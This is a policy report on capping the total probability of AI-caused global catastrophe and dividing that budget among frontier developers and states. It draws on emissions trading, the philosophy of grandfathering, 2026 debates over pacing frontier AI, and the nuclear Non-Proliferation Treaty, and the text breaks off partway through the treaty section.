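# Principles for dividing a global catastrophic AI risk budget among developers and states

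## What is a catastrophic AI risk budget, and what does dividing it mean?

A catastrophic AI risk budget is a limit on the total probability that AI causes a global catastrophe in a stated period, counted across all the developers and states it covers. Dividing the budget means deciding how much of that probability each of them may contribute. This resembles a cap on carbon dioxide, under which a regulator fixes total emissions and then issues permits that add up to the cap. No government has adopted anything like this for AI.

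The idea matters because several organisations build the most capable general AI models at the same time. These frontier developers, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, largely decide for themselves what to train and release. Everyone bears the combined risk of those decisions, including the many people in countries without a frontier developer. The dangers that companies and regulators discuss most are misuse, such as help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, and loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developers' intentions.

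### Catastrophe, threshold, budget, share

There is no agreed threshold at which harm becomes catastrophe. Two American state laws on frontier developers, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, set a low one. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that both define a catastrophic risk as one that could materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of damage. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reports that one company's framework starts at thousands of people dead or injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars lost. Irreversible takeover by AI systems would be far worse than either, and is the subject of *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Takeover has no single starting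 point either. It could be marked as early as when a chief executive can no longer switch off the company's own data centre, or as late as a billion deaths, by which time governments might long since have lost the power to intervene.

A risk budget needs one threshold for what counts as a catastrophe, applied to everyone, because otherwise two developers' risk figures cannot be added. In this report, a global catastrophe means mass death across many countries or a permanent loss of human control over AI, which is far above the statutory threshold.

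A risk threshold is a limit on how much estimated risk is acceptable, where risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung took the concept from older industries in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024). In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and as broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

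One of those limits applies to each hour of flying and the other to each plant, so neither caps the total risk. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos et al., 2025) converts the aviation figure into one catastrophic event per 114,155 plane-years. If 10,000 aircraft were always in the air, all exactly at that limit, the world would lose one about every eleven years. With 20,000 aircraft it would lose one twice as often, even though every aircraft still met the limit.

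A risk budget caps the total risk that developers and states may create together. A share is the part of that budget one developer or state may use, and a claimant is any developer or state that asks for a share. A share is an unusual entitlement because it permits a chance of harm, so a disaster can happen in a year when a developer stays within its share, and a developer can exceed its share many times over without any disaster that year.

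A risk budget also depends on the period it covers and where the harm it counts can occur. Koessler and colleagues point out that a shorter period calls for a stricter limit, because it covers a smaller part of the overall risk. Twelve months would suit the business cycle, but a biological weapon may take several years to develop, so some of the harm a developer sets in motion this year would not count toward this year's budget. Koessler and colleagues also see reason to count harm anywhere in the world, since frontier developers sell everywhere, and to require, at a minimum, that the harm would not have happened without the model.

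### Why a limit on each developer does not fix the total

Suppose that *n* developers each run a probability *p* of causing a catastrophe in a year, independently of one another. The chance that one of them gets through the year safely is 1 − *p*. The chance that all of them do is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one catastrophe is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

which is close to *np* when *p* is small. Three developers at 1% give 2.97%. Ten give 9.6%, and fifty give 39.5%. A per-developer threshold fixes *p* and leaves *n* free.

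Real developers are not independent, since they copy one another's methods and hire one another's staff. A shared flaw could make several fail together, which would bring the chance of at least one catastrophe below the formula's figure. The sum of the developers' separate probabilities is still an upper bound on that chance, whatever the correlation between their failures.

The sum can still leave out risk that belongs to no single developer. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) mentions unforeseen harms caused by interactions between different companies' systems. Competition can also create such risk. Koessler and colleagues worry about a company that justifies reckless behaviour partly by the recklessness it expects of its rivals. If two companies each take more risk because of the other, someone has to decide which company to attribute the extra risk to, and no formula can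 settle that.

The AI Futures Project gives an example with several companies. Its imagined assessors judge that, at full speed, going from AI that fully automates coding to AI that beats top human experts at virtually every cognitive task would take 1.5 years. Developing AI at that pace throughout this period carries a 75% chance of irreversible takeover. If outside assessors hold each company to a maximum level of risk, the chance falls to around 40% while the United States stays ahead of China. Assuming three frontier companies, the project puts the average risk at roughly 1% per month.

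The project's sample rule, "companies must incur less than 1% existential risk per month", suggests that the 1% applies to each of the three companies separately. If each incurs 1%, the chance of getting through a month without catastrophe is 0.99 cubed, or 0.970, and the cumulative risk reaches 40% after about 17 months, which fits the story. If the 1% covered all three together, reaching 40% would take about 51 months. If three more companies arrived and each kept to its own 1%, the cumulative risk would reach 40% in eight and a half months.

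The project itself calls 1% a month enormously high and contrasts it with the one-in-a-billion aviation limit. It also expects the early months to carry less risk than the later ones, so the monthly maximum would have to be above the average. Both points concern the size of the limit, and the arithmetic is the same at any size.

### Does anyone set a total?

No law or company framework described in the recent literature sets a numerical budget for catastrophic AI risk. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to publish thresholds beyond which severe risks would be intolerable, and each company then wrote its own. Most of these thresholds describe what a model can do and attach no probability. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) gives the example of "meaningful uplift" towards a biological weapon, which identifies the right concern but includes no number a regulator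 could enforce. The review of company frameworks already mentioned has a criterion for stating the tolerance for every risk fully in numbers, as severity times probability. The company whose framework refers to thousands of dead or injured scored 0% on it.

Neither SB 53 nor the European Union's AI Act adds one company's risk to another's. SB 53 penalises a developer only for failing to follow its own framework, as Anterola and colleagues note. The AI Act applies extra duties to each general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, treating each model separately.

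Anterola and colleagues collect statements in which AI companies acknowledge that they don't individually control the total risk. Anthropic describes safety as "a collective action problem" whose overall level of risk depends on several developers. Google DeepMind writes that its framework protects society only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection. OpenAI measures marginal risk, the difference a model makes to the risk that already exists. Anterola and colleagues propose common minimum thresholds that outsiders could audit. These would usefully stop a company from gaining an edge by choosing a weaker trigger, but they would still apply to each company separately and would not limit the number of companies.

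Researchers have come close to the idea of a shared total several times but have usually stopped short of it. Koessler and colleagues wrote for individual companies deciding whether to train or release a model. For dangers that exist without AI, such as cyberattacks, they preferred to limit the increase in risk that AI causes, but found it unclear whether the baseline should include competitors' systems. Most of the problem lies in that question, because if the baseline includes rivals' systems, each developer measures its added risk against a world that the others have already made more dangerous.

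Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that absolute risk can climb across the industry undetected when developers use different baselines, such as their own previous model or their competitors' models. For a hypothetical example, if each new model is allowed to be 10% riskier than the last one on the market, ten releases could all pass and still multiply the risk by 2.6. Ziosi and colleagues list this industry-wide build-up as an open problem. They add that even for a single system, methods for combining several separate risks into one verdict remain underdeveloped.

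The phrase "risk budget" is already used in a narrower sense. Campos and colleagues define risk tolerance as the aggregate level of risk that society will accept from AI systems, and they think regulators should set it. They liken this tolerance to a budget that developers may "spend" on different capabilities, for example by allocating more to coding if that is the priority. This skips the step of dividing society's tolerance among developers. If five developers each treated the whole tolerance as their own, society would carry about five times the risk it had agreed to. In *Risk Tiers*, the budget belongs to a single system, and the developer adds safety measures until the system's risk falls to an acceptable level. *CENTRY* (2026) splits a budget among the data, hardware and models inside one AI system. It warns that a system can meet its total while one component exceeds its limit, because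 another has left part of its own unused. Similarly, a regulator who watched only the total across developers could miss one that was far over its share.

Caputo and colleagues, reporting on a meeting of experts at Oxford, write that discussion tends to focus on the risk management of individual companies, "but society is accepting risk from all companies collectively." They found it hard to say what the overall level of risk is or how much each system contributes to it.

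Rocket launch regulation is a small precedent for a combined limit. American regulators once limited the risks from explosive debris, toxic release and blast separately, to 30 in a million each per launch. They replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for the three combined, as Koessler and colleagues recount. The total barely changed, but an operator could now run more of one risk and less of another. All three risks came from one operator's launch, however, so no operator had to take part of the limit from a competitor.

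### Why real rules divide something else

The proposal to share out catastrophic risk directly, like carbon permits, dates from about 2016, when a contributor to an online forum suggested freely tradable "risk contracts". Anyone who wanted to run an experiment that might destroy the world would first have to buy enough of the risk budget. Each living person would start with a tiny allowance, such as a probability of 10⁻¹⁵, or less than 1 in 100,000 for all of humanity together. A seller would have to deduct something for the chance that the buyer might break the contract. Anyone who built an intelligent machine would have to give it a budget too, and the machine would have to pass on part of that budget to any machine it built.

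Other members of the forum objected that carbon dioxide, unlike this kind of risk, is easy to measure and has roughly linear effects, so that one can add up the tonnes. The proposer correctly replied to the objection about linearity that the error from adding small probabilities is negligible, as it would be with a budget of 1 in 1,000. The error is serious when the probabilities are larger. One critic gave the example of Russian roulette, where seven pulls at one chance in six add up to seven-sixths, more than certainty, while the true chance of dying is 72%. In the AI Futures illustration, 3% a month for 17 months adds up to 51%, while the true figure is 40%.

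The same critic argued that a risk budget refills. A person who has survived a gamble has a whole future again, so it makes no sense to keep deducting that gamble from a lifetime allowance. A yearly budget is consistent with this argument because it resets each January. But risk still accumulates over the years, and a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 comes to 9.5% over a century.

The valid objection is that catastrophic AI risk can't be measured the way carbon emissions can. A power station's owner can calculate its emissions from the fuel it burns, and a tonne is the same amount whoever emits it. No instrument measures the probability of a catastrophe. Experience doesn't correct a bad estimate in time either, because a year without a catastrophe is almost equally likely whether the true annual risk was 1 in 1,000 (99.9%) or 1 in 100 (99%). Koessler and colleagues list further reasons why AI risk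 is hard to estimate: there are few past incidents to learn from, the worst outcomes are rare and partly unimagined, and companies know what their models can do while governments know more about who might misuse them. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) analyses a public consultation in which one participant wrote that "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability."

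The proposer of risk contracts also replied that a regulator needs only an upper bound. Rocket engineers calculate failure rates for components and use them to decide how many spares to carry. But such a bound covers only the failures somebody thought of. The critics cited Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that collapsed despite its models' low risk estimates, and warned that people who trust a calculation often take more of the risks it leaves out.

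Some dangers are easier to estimate than others. For cyberattacks, Anterola and colleagues multiply the expected number of attacks in a year by the chance that each succeeds and the harm done if it does, then subtract the harm expected without AI. Even their starting figure is uncertain, at about $500 billion a year of cybercrime worldwide with a range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. They judge the evidence on biological weapons too thin to support any numerical floor.

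In practice, rules divide proxies, which are quantities that an inspector can check and that roughly track the risk. Koessler and colleagues rank the candidates. Training compute, the amount of computation used to make a model, is easy to measure, and developers can forecast it before they begin, but Koessler and colleagues call it "a very imperfect proxy for risk". Capability is a closer proxy, but it takes more work to test and doesn't account for how many people want to misuse a model or how well society has prepared. An estimate of the risk itself is ideal in theory but currently too unreliable to be the sole basis for a decision.

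Experts disagree about how much thresholds should rely on compute. Schuett and colleagues surveyed 166 experts on 98 statements in the autumn of 2024. The most divisive statement was that some thresholds should use training compute, although the experts widely agreed that compute alone should not determine whether a system's risk is unacceptable. The statement with the most support was that outsiders should be able to verify a threshold, which favours compute because it is the proxy they can verify most easily. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) criticizes compute because algorithms keep getting more efficient and because the figure does not reflect how widely people use a model, but says it may still be the most attractive measure of cost. The AI Futures Project would start with a stopgap pause on improving frontier models. It would then either set minimum fractions of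 compute for serving customers and for published safety research, or limit the capability of the models that companies use in AI research. It calls all of these imperfect proxies.

A regulator that divides a proxy for risk, such as computing power, can end up dividing the risk itself in different proportions. Suppose two developers receive equal amounts of computing power, but one is careless and creates twice as much risk with each unit. The risk is then split two to one. If algorithms improve so that the same computing power produces more dangerous models, the total risk rises even though the allocations stay the same. The regulator therefore has to keep revising the rate at which it converts the proxy into risk, and each developer will have views on what its own rate should be.

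### An invented example

An example with made-up figures lets us compare rules for dividing the budget before we settle how to measure risk. Suppose there are four developers, and one unit of risk is a 1-in-100,000 chance of catastrophe in a year. The whole budget is 100 units, or a 1-in-1,000 chance. This is strict compared with the AI Futures illustration, where three companies at 1% a month each would use about 30,000 units in a year.

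| Developer | Home state | Risk now (units a year) | Share of world use | Benefit per unit of risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | X | 120 | 40% | 2 |
| B | X | 80 | 40% | 5 |
| C | Y | 40 | 10% | 3 |
| D | Z | 10 | 10% | 8 |
| Total | | 250 | 100% | |

State X has 400 million people, Y has 1.4 billion and Z has 200 million. W is all the states without a frontier developer, which together have 6 billion people. Benefit is measured in the same arbitrary points for all four developers.

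Together the developers cause 250 units of risk, a 1 in 400 chance of catastrophe each year. (The exact formula gives 249.8, so adding the individual risks is accurate enough.) They have to give up 150 units between them, and the rule of division determines how much each gives up. An ordinary threshold would not achieve this reduction. If a regulator told each developer to stay below 100 units, only A would have to cut its risk, the total would fall only to 230, and a fifth developer could then add up to 100 more.

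The example flatters the regulator, who knows every number in the table. Real figures would be estimates, and the developers would dispute them.

### Three tests for a rule

A rule for dividing the budget has to be judged by three tests. The fairness test is whether everyone affected has a reason to accept the rule other than somebody else's power. That includes the people of W, who cause none of the risk but make up three-quarters of those exposed to it. Koessler and colleagues observe that risk thresholds are based mostly on the principle of utility, which weighs total harm against total benefit, so fairness has to be built into their design. For example, American oil and gas facilities must meet stricter limits where the people at risk are in schools, hospitals or prisons.

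The second test is what incentives the rule creates, both once it is in force and in the months between its announcement and its start. A good rule rewards reducing risk, but a bad one may reward taking more risk or misreporting it. Koessler and colleagues expect any risk threshold to tempt companies to give low estimates, and shares would give them the same motive. For example, a developer with a share of 40 units could run two projects instead of one by understating the risk of each as 20 units rather than 40.

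The third test is entrenchment, or how much a rule protects those already ahead. An incumbent is a developer or state at or near the frontier when the rule takes effect, and a latecomer is one that gets there later or wants to. Any cap makes entry harder, because others may already hold the units a latecomer needs. The test therefore identifies rules that treat otherwise equal incumbents and latecomers differently. For example, a rule would be protecting D's early start if a new developer in W could show that it was as safe and useful as D but still could not get a share on the same terms.

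## Should those already taking the risk keep their share?

Grandfathering allocates shares in proportion to past or present activity. The regulator chooses a baseline period, measures each claimant's activity in it, and multiplies that amount by the cap divided by total activity. In the four-developer example, the developers cause 250 units of risk in total and the budget is 100, so each developer's share is 0.4 times the risk it causes.

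| Developer | Risk now | Grandfathered share | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 48 | 72 |
| B | 80 | 32 | 48 |
| C | 40 | 16 | 24 |
| D | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Total | 250 | 100 | 150 |

Every developer cuts its risk by the same 60%. But A and B each supply 40% of world use, and A receives 50% more units than B only because it has been more dangerous. D produces the most benefit per unit of risk but receives only 4 units. State X has 5% of the world's people and its two companies hold 80 units, while the 6 billion people of W have none. A fifth developer that starts up next year gets nothing because it has no record.

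Once the regulator has fixed the baseline, the rule gives developers a reason to find safer methods. Nothing a developer does later can change the baseline, so one that finds a safer method keeps its units and can use them for something else. Before the baseline is fixed, though, developers can get a larger share by taking more risk.

### How governments gave away emission allowances

Congress set the best-known precedent in 1990, when it capped sulphur dioxide emissions from American power plants to reduce acid rain. It created one allowance for each ton under the cap and gave nearly all of the allowances to existing plants for free. In the first phase, which began in 1995, a plant's allocation was its average yearly fuel use in 1985–87, in British thermal units (Btu), times a standard rate of 2.5 pounds of sulphur dioxide per million Btu. A plant that had burned 40 trillion Btu of fuel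 a year got allowances for 50,000 tons. In the second phase, from 2000, the basic rate was 1.2 pounds, which would give the same plant 24,000 tons.

The American programme based each plant's allowances on the fuel it had burned, not the pollution it had emitted, so a plant that burned high-sulphur coal got no more than an equally large plant that burned low-sulphur coal. An AI regulator could copy this by multiplying each developer's past activity, such as the computing power it used, by a standard risk rate. A developer would then gain nothing from having been more careless than another. Latecomers would still start with nothing, like most power stations built after the American programme began, which had to buy their allowances.

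The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 applied grandfathering to countries. It set limits for 2008–12 as percentages of past emissions, usually those of 1990. The limit was 92% for the European Union as a whole and 100% for Russia and Ukraine. Soviet industry had collapsed after 1990. By 2012 Russia's emissions were about a third below their 1990 level and Ukraine's were more than half below, so the two countries held roughly eight billion tonnes of entitlement that they didn't need. Critics called this surplus "hot air", since a country that bought it could emit more without anyone else making a new cut. The same could happen with AI. If A had since closed the products behind 80 of its 120 units, it would need only 40 and could sell 8 of its 48-unit share.

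The European Union's Emissions Trading System began in 2005 and covered power stations and heavy industry. Member states had to give out at least 95% of allowances free in the first three years and at least 90% in the next five, mostly on the basis of past emissions. Power companies then charged their customers for the free allowances. This was ordinary pricing, because a company that burns coal uses up an allowance it could have sold, and so counts the allowance's market price as a cost. If an allowance to emit one tonne costs €20 and a coal plant emits 0.9 tonnes per megawatt-hour, the plant's owner will want €18 more per megawatt-hour. If coal plants set the market price, everyone's electricity goes up by that amount, and the owner keeps the extra €18 because the allowance was free.

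*CO2 cost pass-through and windfall profits in the power sector* (Sijm, Neuhoff and Chen, 2006) estimated that German and Dutch power companies passed on between 60% and 100% of the cost of allowances. A 2008 study by the consultancy Point Carbon for the environmental group WWF put the likely windfall in Germany, Britain, Italy, Poland and Spain at €23 billion to €71 billion over 2008–12. The range is wide because the windfall depends on the carbon price and on how much of it companies could pass on. American utilities had less room to pass on such costs in the 1990s, because state regulators usually based their prices on actual spending.

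The windfalls were a main reason the EU changed how it allocated allowances. From 2013 most power companies had to buy their allowances at auction, and governments received the revenue. Manufacturers exposed to foreign competition kept many free allowances, which the EU began calculating from efficiency benchmarks.

A free share of a risk budget would also be worth money. If the cap made advanced AI scarce, prices would rise, and those who held shares would collect the increase. If a unit could be sold for $100 million, A's free share would be a gift of $4.8 billion, none of which would go to the people exposed to the risk.

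### When the first allocation does not matter

Economists have argued for worrying less about who gets the permits because, under certain conditions, trading brings a capped system to the same final use of permits, at the same lowest total cost, whoever received them at the start. Hahn and Stavins (2011) call this the independence property in *The Effect of Allowance Allocations on Cap-and-Trade System Performance*. A company that got its permits free gives up the sale price each time it uses one, so it faces the same choice as a company that has to buy them. The government can then set the cap to protect the environment and hand out the permits to be fair or win votes.

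In the example, suppose that each developer's profit from a unit of risk matches the benefit in the table, and that none of them wants more units than it uses now. D, B and C would all outbid A. Starting from the grandfathered shares, A would sell 48 units and C would sell 6, while B would buy 48 and D would buy 6. They would finish with 0 for A, 80 for B, 10 for C and 10 for D. If each developer had started with 25 units, trading would have led to the same final shares, but the payments would differ because A would have had 25 units to sell instead of 48.

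Hahn and Stavins list several things that can break this property, including high transaction costs, companies that can influence prices, companies that don't try to minimise their costs, and allocations that depend on what a company does later. They found support for the property in some real trading systems but not all. Fowlie and Perloff (2013) tested it in a market for nitrogen oxide permits in southern California and could not reject the hypothesis that factories' emissions were independent of their initial allocations.

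The sulphur dioxide market had hundreds of factories, most of which were not each other's main competitors. A market in AI risk might have four traders. If A sold 48 units to B, it would help its closest rival overtake it, so it might refuse even a price well above what the units earned it. States may be even less willing to sell to each other. The regulator would also have to be sure that a unit A gave up was the same size as a unit B used, which is much harder to check than a ton of sulphur dioxide.

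Without trading, the initial allocation is final. In the example, the grandfathered shares would then produce 336 points of benefit, about a third less than the 510 produced after trading. So the moral case for giving A its 48 units can't rely on a market to correct the allocation later.

### The claim of the first user

For a long time, hardly any philosopher defended grandfathering, which lets existing users keep their share. The political theorist Simon Caney wrote that he knew of none who did. Luc Bovens quotes this remark at the start of *A Lockean Defense of Grandfathering Emission Rights* (2011), in which he tries to defend the idea.

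Bovens starts with John Locke's theory of property in land. People may fence off and work parts of an unused common as long as they waste nothing and leave "enough and as good" for others, which Bovens takes to mean that some people gain and nobody becomes worse off. Some take large plots, some take small ones and some prefer to work for wages. Fencing has to stop when more of it would start to harm others. The existing plots are unequal, but their owners acquired them fairly and keep them. Bovens applies the same reasoning to the atmosphere's capacity to absorb greenhouse gases. Early factories used a little of it and harmed nobody. Once the capacity ran short, the world had to close the common, and past use had given the early users a claim to go on emitting. Anyone who wanted to emit more would have to buy the right from them.

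Bovens admits that in this bare form the argument is "problematic if not forthright laughable", but asks why it should have some appeal for land and none for air. To the objection that air can't be fenced, Bovens replies that the fish in a lake are also hard to divide, and that a catch quota based on past fishing serves the same purpose there as a fence. A harder problem is that countries went on emitting long after the harmless stage. Bovens compares them to farmers who plant orchards of different sizes and discover too late that the shared water supply can't support them all. Everyone agrees that the farmers must cut back. The question is whether people who never planted a tree should now get as much water as those who did.

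Bovens cites an objection to the Lockean argument from Eric Neumayer, who argued that even the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick allowed people to take property only if this did not worsen the situation of others, and that global warming plainly does worsen it. Mevis (2011) reports in *Harvesting the flow, without dipping into the stock* that Bovens himself stressed this condition in a lecture. In *A Luck-Based Moral Defense of Grandfathering* (2017), the philosophers Meyer and Sanklecha concluded that the Lockean argument fails and looked to the idea of luck for a different basis for grandfathering.

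The argument is weaker still for catastrophic AI risk. As Bovens says, the first steam engine harmed no one in Tuvalu, because the air could absorb its smoke. There is no similar capacity to absorb risk, so the first unit a developer creates already endangers everyone alive. The developer is using up other people's safety, which was never an unclaimed resource like fish in a common fishery.

A defender could reply that AI also brings benefits, so a person in W might be better off even after counting the risk. Bovens makes a similar point about the industrial revolution, which reduced poverty in countries that industrialised much later. This is the best reply available, but even if it worked, it would show only that the early developers did nothing wrong, not that they have a claim to larger shares in future. In this reply, the risk is acceptable because the people exposed to it benefit, so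 a developer that offers them more benefit for the same risk (D in the example) has the better claim, whether it started first or last.

### The cost of stopping

*Moderate Emissions Grandfathering* (Knight, 2013) defends the more modest position that past emissions are one reason to give a country a larger share, though other reasons may outweigh it. Its argument is that early users suffer more from having to change, not that they have earned a larger share.

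Knight imagines two equally rich countries, High, which emits 10 tonnes, and Low, which emits 5. They must cut their combined emissions to 10 tonnes. Equal shares would take 5 tonnes from High and nothing from Low, while strict grandfathering would leave High with 6.67 and Low with 3.33. Knight suggests 6 for High and 4 for Low, and thinks this would probably do the most for total welfare. A poor country would have a stronger claim than either. Knight says the split might still be 4 to 6 between High and Poor but 3 to 7 between Low and Poor, because High would find the cuts harder than Low would.

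Knight gives no general formula, but the 6 and 4 happen to match a mixture of three-fifths strict grandfathering and two-fifths equal shares. The same mixture in the AI example would give A 38.8 units, B 29.2, C 19.6 and D 12.4. A would still get the most, but its share would be about three times D's instead of twelve times.

Another version of this argument appeals to settled expectations. People in rich countries have planned their lives around cars, and a sudden cut in emissions would upset those plans. Knight takes this argument from Wesley and Peterson, who also saw its flaw, which is that rich countries would mostly be giving up luxuries while poor countries would be giving up necessities. Caney, in a passage Knight quotes, writes that grandfathering "seems perverse". In *Ethical choices behind quantifications of fair contributions under the Paris Agreement* (2021), Dooley and colleagues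 criticise influential climate studies for giving the name "equity" to approaches that favour wealthy countries, including grandfathering.

Part of Knight's argument applies to AI. If A had to withdraw its model overnight, a hospital that had rebuilt its work around the model would suffer, and so would its patients. Those losses matter whatever one thinks of A, and they are a reason to give A time to adjust or to help its customers move. But they don't justify a permanent 48 units, because they fade as the customers move. Knight's argument also rests on the welfare of people, and a company has no welfare apart from that of its customers, staff and owners.

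The developers' own knowledge also weakens their case for keeping their share. Knight considers the objection that nobody should have to compensate people for expensive habits they chose, and answers that many people formed their high-emission habits before the 1990s, when climate change was not well understood. Frontier developers can't say this. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) of working on the risks of AI as early as 2016, long before the company existed. Investors who funded a frontier developer after such public warnings had reason to expect that a limit might come.

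### Paying for agreement

The remaining defence is that those who already use the resource can block a deal, so in practice the deal has to give them something. Bovens says most people see this as like making concessions to the Mafia, which nobody calls fair but which are better than a bloodbath. Congress did something similar in the sulphur dioxide programme when it gave plants in Illinois, Indiana and Ohio an extra 200,000 allowances a year during the first phase. Those states burned a lot of high-sulphur coal and had votes in Congress.

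This defence applies to safety as well as pollution, since a budget protects nobody if the most dangerous developers ignore it. How much it justifies depends on who can refuse to take part. A government can compel a company on its own territory by law, so it doesn't need the company's consent, though it may want its cooperation with inspectors, but no one can compel a powerful state in the same way. The argument is therefore stronger for a concession to state X than for one to developer A, and it supports only as much as X requires to join. If X would join for 60 units, the argument gives no reason to offer 80. It also gives no reason to keep the concession once X has joined and the others can hold it to the agreement.

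### Would the 2026 pacing plans protect the leaders?

A dispute about incumbents began in earnest in September 2026, when Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Amodei asked companies to improve AI models more slowly and proposed three steps. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would then try to coordinate worldwide. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI."

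The November essay outlines legislation based on these ideas. Besides embedded evaluators, it proposes risk assessments, testing and auditing, a limit on how fast AI can be used to build better AI, and a way to control the pace of frontier AI development as a whole. According to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and the government could block training or release.

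Neither plan sets a total risk budget or assigns shares of one. There is also no statute yet. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's head of federal affairs, who said in October that the company was still working out whether and how to turn the pacing ideas into policy language. The plans matter here because a rule can protect those in front without mentioning shares.

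In September, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, told Anthropic and OpenAI to go ahead and slow down by themselves, but to stop asking for a suspension of antitrust law "so you can form a cartel" (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). After the November essay, he called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the leading companies would get rules written to suit themselves. As VandeHei and Allen report the argument, big laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, but the many businesses building small custom models can't.

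Critics with very different politics agree with part of this. Dave Karpf, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), accepts that Amodei believes what he writes, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race at the time and that every proposal would benefit it. The government would require Anthropic's rivals to adopt tests and audits that Anthropic already has. Karpf also doubts that embedded evaluators would stay independent, because if they earn a fifth as much as the staff around them, they will end up applying for jobs at the companies they evaluate. Thompson, in *Frontier Overhangs* (2026), also thinks the concern is sincere, but argues that a slowdown would happen to solve several business problems that rapid improvement has created for the leading companies.

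The critics' motives have drawn suspicion too. The Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), from a campaign group, points to Sacks's own extensive investments in AI. Suspicions about motive settle little, because people can sincerely propose rules that entrench their own position, and critics can be right that the rules do this even when they have interests of their own.

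The stock market's reaction has been mixed. AI shares fell after the September essay, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* treats that reaction as a strong incentive against slowing down. It describes the companies as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, in which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down alone while the other takes advantage. Sacks's advice to slow down voluntarily faces the same problem. But in November, Anthropic's own shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news of the second plan, according to Parekh (2026), *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*. Investors may have thought that the plan favoured Anthropic, or they may have been relieved that its voluntary measures were so mild, since the company is making itself wait 14 days rather than 60 to 90.

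Sacks is right about the arithmetic of fixed costs. A compliance team that costs $20 million a year takes 0.1% of revenue at a company with sales of $20 billion, and 4% at one with sales of $500 million. The usual answer is to exempt small companies. Amodei has pointed to California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which apply their main duties only above $500 million in annual revenue, though Lawfare notes that startups dispute whether such cut-offs spare them. Exempting small companies also reduces safety, and VandeHei and Allen add that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models, especially those that anyone can download and alter. A regulator could instead pay for the evaluators with a levy on revenue, which would remove much of the advantage of size without exempting anyone from the tests.

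Whether the speed limit works against the leader depends on who has to observe the waiting period. Suppose a leader and a follower each need six months to build a new model, and the follower is six months behind. If both must wait three months after each model, the follower stays six months behind. If only a developer that has moved beyond all existing models must wait, the follower gains three months with every model and catches up after eighteen months.

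Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* that in September Amodei had considered two ways to pace the frontier: limiting the computing power that companies use to make models more capable, or blocking models that pass a capability threshold without matching safeguards. He now prefers the threshold, which is better for latecomers. It would hold every model to the same standard and would apply to the leader's models first. A limit on computing power set as a percentage of each company's current use would be grandfathering. The maximum risk per company that the AI Futures Project favours would also treat old and new companies alike.

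An agreement among companies on the pace of progress is more worrying. The companies negotiating it would be the current leaders, and the simplest bargain for them is one in which each keeps its place. If a government suspended antitrust law to allow this, it could limit the damage by setting the terms itself, publishing them and letting any company join on the same conditions. The November plan goes some way towards that by asking for legislation. As quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), it also leaves states free to pass stricter laws and would not let a company escape liability for harm by showing that it had complied with the federal rules. Both provisions would make it harder for a leading company to use those rules to protect itself.

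The law's treatment of models already in use could matter more than any of these provisions. Legislators often apply a new standard only to new things, because the owners of old ones object. American air pollution law did this decades before the sulphur dioxide programme. Potts explains in *Trading Grandfathered Air* that industrial plants from before 1971 face the loosest limits as long as their owners don't significantly modify them. A new power station might need $100 million of cleaning equipment that an old one didn't, so owners kept the old ones running. Some that had seemed close to retirement in 1970 were still running 45 years later, and their owners had good reason to spend money defending the exemption. If a law on frontier AI tested only new models, a developer with a risky old model would have a similar incentive to keep using it, while a newcomer with a safer model would have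 to pass the test.

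## What does the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty show about privileging the first powers?

The best-known international rule that favours those who started early is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, or NPT. Governments began signing it on 1 July 1968, it took effect in 1970, and nearly every state has since joined. Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 (*Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the United Nations disarmament office, UNODA). Five states qualify: the United States, Russia (as heir to the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China. China first tested a device in October 1964, little more than two years before the cutoff. India first tested one in 1974, so it could join only by giving up its weapons.

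### The bargain

Article I commits the five nuclear-weapon states not to hand nuclear weapons to anyone or help other states make them. Article II commits all other parties not to make or acquire them. Article III requires those other parties, but not the five, to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that they aren't diverting nuclear material to bombs. Article IV confirms that all parties may use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes and commits them to sharing the technology. Article VI commits every party, including the five, to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament, but it sets no deadline or target and provides for no inspections.

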